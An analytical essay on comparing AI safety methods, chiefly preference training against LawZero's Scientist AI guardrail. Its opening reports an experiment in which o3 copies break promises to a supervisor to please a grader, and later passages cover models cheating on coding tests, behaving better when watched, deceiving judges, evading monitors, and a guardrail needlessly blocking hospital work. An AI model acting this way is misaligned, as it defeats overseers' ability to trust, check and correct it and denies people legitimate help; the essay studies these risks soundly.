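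A model might do what its developers want, or it might do whatever it expects to be rewarded by its grader, the automatic process that scores its work. The two motives produce the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, the researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and training manuals. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. In the other copy's documents, the preferences were swapped. No document showed a model acting on these preferences, because the copies might then have imitated that behaviour. The researchers also didn't state the preferences in a prompt, because a capable model may recognise such a prompt as a test.

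Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool and complete a coding task that required that tool. The table gives the share of about 300 attempts in which the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

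A second experiment used harmless questions of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Højmark and colleagues tested four saved versions of the model on 14 sets of coding tasks, training 36 copies of each version to cover every combination of beliefs. As the original training went on, the model increasingly sided with the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. Its choices among those three changed comparatively little. If later versions were merely better at absorbing documents, those choices should have shifted too.

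The researchers also tried the technique on models whose motives they thought they knew. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained two models to cheat on coding tests. One shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. The other shifted by only 15 points, compared with 2 without the training. The technique did less well on a model the team had trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

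This is good evidence that training can make a model more sensitive to its grader, but it comes from one run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. The rise was also weak or uncertain in some task sets. None of the versions had received the safety training that OpenAI gives its products, so the percentages don't measure how often a released model breaks promises.

The run also did not use preference training, in which the grader learns from people's choices. The result counts against preference training only to the extent that both kinds of training push a model towards a high score from an imperfect grader. That similarity is close enough to worry about, and the fault has a general cause. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to argue that reward-seeking becomes more likely as the training tasks become more varied, because thinking about the reward works in all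 of them, unlike a trick for one task.

After learning that the grader rewards honesty, the late version broke its promise 9% of the time, compared with 24% for the early version. Developers who improve their graders may therefore get better behaviour, at least while the model believes that a grader is watching. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, explains that the fault could still be hard to remove, because punishing bad behaviour may teach a model only what the grader now wants. A fault that lasts may still be manageable, and Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* proposes ways to reduce the danger from models that care mainly about scoring well.

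The alternatives may share the fault, depending on how developers build them. A Scientist AI trained from scratch with consequence invariance would not get the usual reward for pleasing people, but the cheaper version starts from an existing large model and could inherit whatever that model had learned about graders. In Guaranteed Safe AI, the verifier is also a grader if a network learns by getting its plans past it. This is harmless if the specification is right, but dangerous if the network discovers what the specification left out.

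Interpretability tools can help detect the problem. Højmark and colleagues report that a monitor reading the activations of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where the model wrote nothing about it. But if developers trained a model until such a monitor stopped raising alarms, the monitor would become another grader.

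### Who has to prove what

A company that releases a model can hurt people this week, while a researcher with an idea on paper usually can't. It seems reasonable to ask more of the company, and a single rule about expected benefit leads to the same conclusion. Let p be the chance that a model is safe, B the benefit of releasing it if it is, and H the harm if it isn't. Releasing it is worthwhile only if pB > (1 − p)H, which means

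p > H / (B + H)

If deploying an unsafe model would do 99 times as much harm as deploying a safe one would do good, the company has to be more than 99% sure that the model is safe before deploying it. A research grant that would bring a benefit 100 times its cost if the project succeeded, and nothing otherwise, is worth paying for if the chance of success is above 1%. A person who sets these two thresholds is applying the same standard to both decisions, which is that the expected benefit must exceed the expected loss.

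Casper and colleagues mention that regulators could impose such a burden by prohibiting a model's release until it meets critical standards, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with new treatments. The burden would apply to any release, whatever type of safety method it used. However elegant its theorem, LawZero would have to meet this burden before another company relied on Scientist AI to guard its agents.

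A company should have to justify releasing the whole system, with whatever safeguards it has, and not just its use of a particular safety technique. If only the technique needed justifying, the company could drop preference training and release the raw text predictor underneath. Pattison describes how such a model, when someone asks for help with a contract, might just repeat the question. Even after further training on examples of helpful answers, it might readily help with a terrible crime. Removing the unproven technique would have made the product worse.

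People have placed the burden of proof on opposite sides of these disputes. In a comment on *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, one reader argued that it lies with those who believe alignment is solvable, because companies are imposing risks on everybody in the meantime. In a 2021 discussion, an alignment researcher argued that it lies with those who say every current approach will fail, since it's very hard to prove that something can't be done. The two positions are compatible. Someone who claims that no approach can ever work should defend that claim, but people can object to a release without proving it, on the grounds that the company hasn't shown its model to be safe.

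Untested research agendas can also do some harm. The same reader worried that the hope of a solution encourages companies to press ahead and reassures officials who might otherwise intervene. This is a reason for advocates to describe their agendas accurately, and for funders to consider the harm that false confidence can do. But it is a weak reason to require as much proof from an agenda as from a product, because a funder can support a project without telling anyone that it will succeed.

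### Agendas that come too late or never fail

An agenda can be sound and still produce results too late for the decisions it was meant to inform. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that companies start relying on systems whose work nobody can check, and that the agenda helps only if it is ready before then. If it needs five years, its chance of being ready in time is 0.8^5, or about 33%. If it needs ten, the chance is about 11%. In the earlier worked example, learning the agenda's true score was worth 4.9 points. These chances reduce that value to 1.6 points for the five-year agenda and 0.5 for the ten-year one.

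The discount depends heavily on the annual rate, which nobody knows. At 5% a year, the ten-year agenda keeps about 60% of its value. One commenter in 2023 complained that researchers with short AI timelines often treat them as settled, although forecasting projects had spent millions of dollars without confirming any particular model of AI progress. A funder should therefore try several rates before rejecting a slow project.

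In March 2023, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* made the argument from lateness by comparing mechanistic interpretability to doing fundamental physics with particle colliders to make a nuclear reactor safe when someone is about to start it in two hours. The essay still welcomed the work in case there was more time. More than three years later, the field has no full account of a large model, but Anthropic uses tools from it in its monitors. A funder who had applied the reactor comparison to the whole field would have been about right on complete understanding and too harsh on the by-products.

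If preference training works only while people or trustworthy AI judges can assess the results, it will stop working at about the time the slow agenda was supposed to be ready. Lateness is a good reason to give an agenda less money, but it doesn't make preference training any safer after that point.

Some agendas deserve a discount because their supporters cannot name a result that would count against them. The reason is a simple rule of probability. If H is the claim that an agenda will work and E is a successful experiment, then

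P(H) = P(E) × P(H given E) + P(not E) × P(H given not E)

Suppose an advocate thinks the agenda has a 30% chance of working and the experiment has a 50% chance of success. If a success would raise the 30% to 50%, a failure has to lower it to 10%, because the two resulting estimates must average 30%. An advocate who says a failure would leave the estimate at 30% has to say the same about a success. A funder would then learn nothing from the experiment about whether the agenda will work, so the experiment is worth paying for only if it produces something else.

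Young programmes need some protection from this rule, as Lakatos thought, because an early failure may only show that somebody built the apparatus badly. An advocate can allow for that by saying that a failure would lower the estimate only slightly, for example from 30% to 27%. Refusing to lower it at all, however many failures occur, deserves a penalty.

Critics of current training can break the rule too. Someone who believes that training only teaches models to hide their motives can count even good behaviour as evidence, by calling it pretence. Højmark and colleagues ran a test that could have counted against this view, because the gap between their two copies might have stayed flat as training went on. They acknowledge that a flat result would have been hard to interpret on a new model, since their documents might not have changed its beliefs. Their experiment could therefore support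 the view more easily than refute it.

### Saying that nothing is good enough

Someone who says "Nothing we have is adequate" is only comparing the existing methods with a tolerable level of risk, though the claim can sound like a demand for perfection. People also easily mistake it for a ranking, as the 2021 discussion shows.

A founder of the field described most alignment research as "mostly fake or pointless or predictable", with a few exceptions. The researcher who complained about the burden of proof thought this was a double standard. He wrote that people who worked with real machine-learning models normally explained how their research might help, while the founder's own institute had concentrated on the mathematics of ideal reasoning and had not accomplished enough to justify its contempt for everyone else. He added that this attitude had put off newcomers, including some who wrongly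 believed they needed advanced mathematics to contribute. He also listed five lines of work he found promising.

A colleague of the founder replied that this missed the point. As the colleague understood it, the founder thought that nothing, including the institute's own work, had made much difference compared with the size of the problem. Several people on the list of promising work had been praised by the founder or were employed or funded by the institute. The two sides therefore largely agreed about what was relatively good, and arguing over the exact order of "wildly-insufficient things" did not affect the main claim.

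The researcher accepted part of this. He had thought the founder meant that the work was worthless and that the people doing it were pretending to care. The founder's actual claim was that the work was interesting but had not brought a solution significantly closer. Another participant then defended the researcher's first impression, pointing out that nearly all of the institute's public research had been on decision theory and logic, and that it had rarely spoken favourably about experimental work.

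The reply answers the charge of a double standard to the extent that the founder judged his own institute by the same standard. It doesn't show that the standard was set at the right level or that the field fell short of it, which needed a separate argument. The other participant's point also still holds. An institute that spends its money on one kind of research is ranking the options, even if it calls them all inadequate, and people may fairly ask for the evidence behind that choice.

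*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* makes four complaints about the plan to extend RLHF with help from AI systems: it relies too much on improvising, it might well fail, it assumes that events will move slowly enough for developers to adjust, and it might leave them unsure whether they had succeeded. A commenter replied that all four apply just as well to the alternatives, and that most researchers privately say so about their own work.

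The commenter is right that these four complaints are not reasons to rank the plan below its rivals. The essay's more specific objection, that people won't be able to supervise systems much more capable than themselves, doesn't apply equally to every agenda. The essay recommends research into detecting whether a model is honest without relying on human labels, which would avoid the problem if it worked. So the exchange removes most of the case for preferring another agenda, but not the objection about supervision. It also doesn't weaken the essay's main conclusion. If all the plans share the same weaknesses, that is a reason to put more effort into the whole field, which the essay argued for when it estimated that there were about 300 alignment researchers and at least 100,000 people working on machine learning.

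Someone can think every existing technique is inadequate and still work on one. In another online essay, a researcher doubted that the proposed techniques, alone or together, could make a superintelligent system safe without a lot of luck, but he still planned to continue applied research. He argued that limited techniques might be enough for the systems that help find better ones, and that a better scheme would probably need some of the same parts. He conceded that a breakthrough could make the work obsolete, as deep learning did to much of the earlier research on computer vision.

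The claim becomes a nirvana comparison when someone uses it to recommend an alternative without examining that alternative too. Some readers of the 2023 essay concluded that governments should halt the development of advanced AI. Not building a system is a real option rather than an impossible ideal, but governments might achieve only a partial halt. Another reader worried that slowing down in one country would help a rival catch up and lead to a more dangerous race. Supporters of a halt have to compare current policy with a halt that governments could actually achieve, as Demsetz would have insisted, and not with one that everybody obeys.

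### Ideals as yardsticks

Measuring every option against the same ideal, as Demsetz allowed, can mislead, because an option can resemble the ideal more closely and still be worse. The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved a general version of this in 1956, known as the theory of second best. If one of the conditions for the best outcome cannot hold, meeting more of the others may do harm. For instance, a monopoly charges too much and sells too little. If its factories also pollute and nobody can tax the pollution, breaking up the monopoly may increase pollution along with production and leave people worse off.

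RLHF contains an example. Developers usually penalise a model for moving too far from the version it started as. With a perfect reward, the penalty would only get in the way. With the imperfect rewards that exist, as Casper and colleagues note, models trained without it often learn to write nonsense. To see why, let x be how hard training pushes for a high reward and e the error in the reward, and suppose that the quality of the result is

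x − e × x²

If e is zero, pushing harder always improves quality. If e is 0.1, quality peaks at 2.5 when x = 5 and is back to zero by x = 10. A developer who removed the penalty because an ideal system wouldn't need one would lose all the gains from training.

Pattison uses the theory of second best to defend the way companies now align their models. Earlier researchers on fairness often began with a picture of a just world and tried to copy one feature of it. Since race and sex would be irrelevant in such a world, they removed both from the data. But postcodes and names still carried much of the same information, and without the original categories, developers found it harder to notice and correct unfair patterns. Pattison argues that preference training is much less prone to this mistake because it starts from comparisons rather than an ideal.

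The judges only compare answers, but training turns their choices into a score and adjusts the model to raise it. The nonsense text came from optimizing a rough measure too hard, and it makes little difference whether that measure came from a philosopher or from many comparisons. Choosing the better of two answers also can't reveal that both are unacceptable. For that, a company needs a minimum standard, which requires more than a comparison but less than an ideal. Pattison accepts that ideals might become useful again for long-term planning, for duties to do good as well as avoid harm, and for systems that serve several cultures.

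Another of Pattison's arguments, from the same debate in political philosophy, is a better guide. If people choose an ideal because it best serves certain basic values, they can compare real options directly by those values, without using the ideal. For safety methods, this means comparing how much harm each would prevent and what people would have to give up to use it, instead of how closely each resembles a perfectly safe system. A mathematical proof makes a method more like that ideal system, but it matters only to the extent that it prevents harm.

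The theory of second best is also a reason not to give an unfinished agenda credit in proportion to its progress. A company might install a good verifier before anyone has built an adequate world model, and then cut back its testing because its systems now come with certificates. It would have one of the three parts of Guaranteed Safe AI, but its customers could be less safe than before.

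## Ways to make the comparison even

Comparing methods at the same stage of development guards against treating an unfinished method as a finished one, as a company does if it relies on a verifier before anyone has built an adequate world model. Other procedures guard against optimism and favouritism. All of these procedures take some work, and a determined advocate can evade any of them.

### Matching stages

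An evaluator can compare early evidence for both methods, for instance by setting Scientist AI today beside preference training in 2017. Or she can project both methods to the date when somebody will have to choose between them. Either way, she avoids the mistake of comparing today's version of one method with the completed version of the other.

Comparing a new agenda with an older method at the same stage requires a good record of what the older method had shown by then, and the two records may contain different kinds of evidence. In 2017 preference training had working agents but no safety theorem, while Scientist AI now has a theorem but no public prototype. The evaluator can fairly say that preference training had more experimental support at that stage, but nobody has a standard way to weigh a theorem against an experimental result such as an agent learning to do a backflip.

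Comparing future performance requires two forecasts, because the method in use will change too. In the earlier worked example, the method in use had a corrected score of 49 and the agenda 48. Suppose the agenda needs five years, and developers improve the method in use by two points a year. The agenda will then have to compete with a score of 59. If models instead become too capable for their judges to assess reliably, and the method in use loses two points a year, the agenda will have to beat only 39. The ranking therefore depends heavily on whether current training gets better or worse. The evaluator should also allow a larger error for the method in use than she would today, since a five-year forecast is less reliable than a measurement.

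Some advocates accept that their competition may improve. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, someone at LawZero said the staff would still open champagne if other companies' models became so safe that nobody bought LawZero's product.

### One list of questions

Even when two methods are at the same stage, a critic can ask only about the weakest point of each. For example, he might ask only whether preference training can produce a model that fools its judges, and only how many resources formal verification requires. Using the same fixed list of questions for both methods prevents this.

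Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, asked the same four questions about every proposal:

| Criterion | Question |
|---|---|
| Outer alignment | If a model really pursued the objective it was trained on, would people like the result? |
| Inner alignment | Will training produce a model that pursues that objective and not some other one? |
| Training competitiveness | Could a team with a reasonable lead afford this training without losing the lead? |
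| Performance competitiveness | Would the finished system do the jobs people want advanced AI to do? |

A model that learns to win its judges' approval fails on outer alignment if the judges are easy to fool. If the objective is sound but the model learns to pursue something else, it fails on inner alignment. The last two criteria stop an advocate from winning the comparison on safety alone. Hubinger points out that doing nothing is quite safe in itself but doesn't reduce the risk from other people's systems, so he counts it as unacceptable.

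Hubinger also avoided judging proposals by their ideal versions. In one proposal, called debate, AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. Theorists had proved that arbitrarily strong debaters could convince the judge of the right answer to far harder problems than some rival schemes could handle. Hubinger reported this in debate's favour, but added that no real debater is arbitrarily strong and that the practical difference might be very small.

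The overview ends without a ranking because many of the answers were unknown. One proposal, Microscope AI, resembles Scientist AI in relying on a model that only predicts. People would study what the model had learned and make the decisions themselves. Hubinger doubted whether anyone could separate prediction from the pursuit of goals, since a model that answers "What is the best action for this agent?" may have to search for the best action. He also doubted whether human understanding, without AI agents, would be enough for the jobs people wanted done. Six years later, it is still fair to raise both doubts about Bengio's proposal.

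The list has other limits. Hubinger warned that the versions he described were his own and their inventors might not endorse them. He left out approaches outside current machine learning, which would exclude most of agent foundations. His criteria also don't record how good the evidence for each answer is, so a guess and a measurement can look alike. And at least six of the 11 proposals depended on interpretability tools for seeing inside a model. Counting them as six independent chances of success would have been too optimistic, because one disappointing result in interpretability could weaken them all.

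*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) broadened the third criterion to cover how hard a proposal is to carry out, as well as whether a leading team could afford it. Evaluating Scientist AI requires this broader version because the design needs software to sort the training data into claims and facts. Bengio and colleagues specify what the software must do but do not provide a completed algorithm.

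### Writing the failure report first

An untested agenda has no incident reports like those for a method in use, but its advocates can partly make up for this by writing reports of hypothetical failures. Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, recommended that a team starting a project assume it has already failed and explain why. He distinguished this from an ordinary review, in which people discuss what might go wrong. He thought the exercise also made team members less reckless about a project they had invested in and quicker to notice early signs of trouble.

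An imagined failure report from 2030 could list several plausible failures of a Scientist AI guardrail. Attackers might have found a way to get false claims recorded as facts in the training data, which Bengio and colleagues do not rule out. Or the guardrail might have stopped an agent halfway through restoring a hospital's records, because it was designed on the assumption that withholding an answer or an action is the cautious choice.

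A third entry could describe how many small risks add up. The guardrail checks each release separately. Suppose each release it allows adds 0.01 to the log-odds of harm, raising the odds by about 1%, and these increases accumulate. After 1,000 releases, the odds have risen by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, so a risk that began at one in a billion has reached about one in 45,000. Bengio and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest sharing a fixed budget of risk among the releases, but leave the details to future work.

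Defenders of preference training should also do the exercise for the next version of their method. Their report might describe a model that learned to satisfy its graders and then did years of research that nobody could check.

The evidence for premortems is modest. Klein cites a 1989 study in which imagining that an event had already happened made people 30% better at identifying the reasons for an outcome. Collins, in *The premortem*, calls the academic literature thin and notes that this is the only study Klein cites. An evaluator also shouldn't rank methods by the length of their premortem reports, because advocates who imagine 20 failures may be more honest than those who imagine three.

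### Swapping the labels

Advice to be fair helps less than one might hope. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), two of whom had earlier studied how students judged evidence on the death penalty, looked for a remedy in *Considering the opposite*. They suspected that biased people fail to think about possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. They ran two experiments, with 150 participants, according to a library record of the paper. One examined how people take in new evidence on social issues, and the other how people test their impressions of someone's personality.

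In two experiments, researchers got some participants to consider the opposite possibility, either by telling them to or by giving them material that made it more obvious. They told others to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Considering the opposite corrected the bias more in both experiments. A likely reason is that most people already believe they are being fair, so an instruction to be fair gives them nothing new to do.

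People's estimates tend to move towards an estimate they have just heard, an effect called anchoring. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that this effect was weaker in experts who first listed arguments against the number they had heard. A funder who has read that an agenda will score 80 could list reasons why 80 might be wrong before making her own estimate.

An evaluator can check for unequal scrutiny of safety methods by keeping the evidence the same and swapping the names. Suppose Anthropic published a theorem that its training rarely produces a dangerous model, but the bound depended on two numbers that nobody could compute. A supporter of Scientist AI who would dismiss that theorem should ask why she finds LawZero's convincing. Or suppose a prototype of Scientist AI broke into a real company's systems during a test, and LawZero called it an operational failure. A supporter of current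 training should ask whether he would accept that explanation.

A different answer after the swap doesn't prove bias, because the names can carry real information. The supporter might reply that consequence-invariant training, unlike training for approval, gives a reason to expect a small value for the factor by which training can multiply the share of dangerous models. That is a good reply about that factor if she would accept the same reason from Anthropic. Once she has stated the reason, other people can examine it, which is the purpose of the swap. The swap doesn't help with somebody who invents a new reason each time.

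### Deciding in advance what would count

People can always find a reason to discount a result once they have seen it. This is harder if they wrote down beforehand which results would raise or lower their support, and by how much.

Suppose a funder gives an agenda a 30% chance of working. She designs a test that a working method would pass 80% of the time and a failing one 20% of the time. A pass should raise her estimate to 0.24/(0.24 + 0.14), or about 63%, and a failure should lower it to about 10%. If the team instead runs three independent versions and reports only the best result, a method that doesn't work will pass at least once 49% of the time, so a reported pass should raise her estimate only to about 47%. The advance agreement must therefore set the number of attempts as well as the passing score.

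Bengio and colleagues accept that finding many dangerous Predictors in one band would refute their claim, but they don't say how many. They could supply a number. If, in each band, at most one Predictor in a million were dangerous, a random sample of 1,000 from one band would contain a dangerous one at most about 0.1% of the time. LawZero could announce that finding even one in such a sample would count heavily against the one-in-a-million claim. The calculation needs a random sample, so it wouldn't apply to a search in which attackers deliberately looked for dangerous Predictors. The testers would also need a reliable way to recognise a dangerous Predictor.

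A company can make the same commitment about a method in use by naming the test result that would stop a release. On both sides, whoever sets the threshold may choose one they expect to meet. Having a critic help choose the threshold makes this less likely.

### A safety case from both sides

A decision to rely on a system depends on more than the one result a fixed test covers. Engineers in several British industries combine such evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The UK AI Security Institute made safety cases for advanced AI a research agenda in 2024, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and its researchers have since written partial examples.

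*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), one of the institute's examples, shows how the parts of a safety case fit together. The writer starts with a claim about the whole system, then either breaks it into smaller claims or supports it directly with evidence. Where the smaller claims don't logically imply the larger one, the writer has to explain why they are enough. The writer also has to answer defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong.

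For a coding agent on a bank's network, the main claim might be that the agent has less than a 1% chance per year of causing more than £10 million in damage. The smaller claims could be that the agent rarely attempts anything harmful and that a monitor blocks most of its harmful attempts. One defeater is that the agent behaves better when it recognises a test. A developer using preference training would have to answer that with evidence about the agent's behaviour in real use. LawZero would have to answer the equivalent defeater for its guardrail, which is that the agent may hide its purpose from the Predictor.

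The institute held its sketch to its own standard and concluded that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". LawZero calls its 2026 paper a formal safety case, but the paper's theorem doesn't specify a setting and could supply only one branch of a safety case for the bank. The other branches would have to cover everything the theorem leaves out, including the agent.

A safety case can also be persuasive and wrong, especially if the developer writes it and nobody outside checks it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticises existing work on alignment for paying too little attention to hazards over a system's whole life, which established industries expect a safety case to cover. The choice of argument can be another weakness. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists several types, including the argument that a system is no worse than a reference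 baseline. This type is useful for choosing between two monitors, but it doesn't show that either is adequate.

Nobody can yet make both sides in Britain produce one. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that the AI Security Institute has no legal power to make companies share their models. The institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that it isn't seeking to mandate requirements. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists safety evidence before release and independent verification of safety claims as gaps. For now, funders and customers are better placed to insist on one, since they can withhold their money.

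### A worked comparison

The table applies these procedures to preference training and to a Scientist AI Predictor used as a guardrail. It describes the situation in December 2026 for a company that wants to prevent a coding agent from doing serious harm.

| | Preference training | Scientist AI guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Make the agent less likely to attempt harm | Block harmful actions that the agent attempts |
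| Version compared | Training of models now on sale, which companies also monitor | Large Predictor trained from scratch, which nobody has finished |
| Evidence | Years of use, tests and incident reports, but little on work people can't check | A theorem that depends on two unknown numbers; no published test of a finished guardrail |
| Known failures | Flattery, reckless break-ins during tests | None, because there have been no trials |
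| Predicted failures | Deception that judges can't detect | Bad training data, small risks that add up, needless blocking, an agent too capable for its guardrail |
| Cost | Already in developers' budgets | Hundreds of millions of dollars in development; running cost unknown |
| Arrival date | In use | First working products planned for 2027 |
| What would change the verdict | Signs that trained agents deceive their judges on work nobody can check | A fair trial showing whether it catches harm that existing monitors miss, with few false alarms |

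The company should keep preference training and its current monitors, because it has no finished guardrail to choose instead. A funder should pay for a trial of the guardrail. The design has a plausible advantage but hasn't been measured, and a trial is likely to be most informative in such a case.

The row for evidence could change soon. LawZero has published theory and a study of whether language models can detect tampering with their own activations. In July 2026 Nvidia donated computing power for LawZero to train and test parts of Scientist AI at scale. Be Giant reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Those products may not meet the conditions of the proof, so an evaluator should check which version LawZero is demonstrating before recording the result.

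LawZero's development budget is large for an untested method. It began with $40 million from donors, and LawZero (2026) announced in September that Canada and Germany would provide up to C$300 million. The running cost is harder to estimate. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, then estimates the risk of harm from releasing that number and from withholding it. The system withholds the number because the estimated risk from releasing it is 30%. Guarding an agent would similarly take at least two estimates for every action checked.

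Critics might want to add one argument that doesn't belong in the table. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, for a model that can produce any finite text, a program can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the policy. For some policies no such algorithm exists, so perfect filtering can't be guaranteed for every policy. But this applies to a company's existing filters as much as to Scientist AI, and it doesn't show how often either would make mistakes.

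### Rivals or partners

The first row of the table shows that the two methods do different jobs. A guardrail needs an agent to guard, and today's agents have usually had preference training. The direct alternatives to the guardrail are therefore the monitors that companies already run.

Suppose an agent without preference training would attempt something harmful in one task out of 100, training reduces this to one in 10,000, and the guardrail blocks 90% of harmful attempts. Per million tasks, the guardrail alone would let through 1,000 harmful actions, training alone 100, and the two together 10. At these invented rates, replacing training with the guardrail would allow ten times as many harmful actions, while using both would allow a tenth as many. The combination would stop fewer if the attempts that remain after training are also the hardest to spot. If the guardrail blocked only half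 of those, 50 would get through.

*AI Safety* (2026) also treats the approaches as complementary, with the Predictor forecasting an action's consequences and partly independent controls checking its judgement. According to The Logic, LawZero's immediate plan is a tool that companies could attach to existing models.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) raises a serious objection to this arrangement. Bengio and his co-authors had accepted that a guardrail must be as intelligent as the system it oversees. If LawZero can build a trustworthy system that is equally capable and costs about as much to run, it is unclear why anyone would still use the untrusted one. One answer is that a Predictor only estimates probabilities, while customers want an agent that does the work. Checking a proposed action may also take less computing than thinking of it. But if the guardrail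 does have to match the agent's intelligence, LawZero will need to train a new one whenever other companies release a much stronger model.

The partnership may also be weaker than a replacement would be. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier paper by Bengio's team, says more research is needed on whether a guardrail could guarantee safety, especially when the agent hides its goals. It suggests that stronger guarantees would require constraints on the agent's own design, and that a Scientist AI turned into an agent would be a good starting point. That agent would compete directly with preference-trained ones, so it would need its own column in the table. The evidence row in that column would show no proof until Bengio finishes one.
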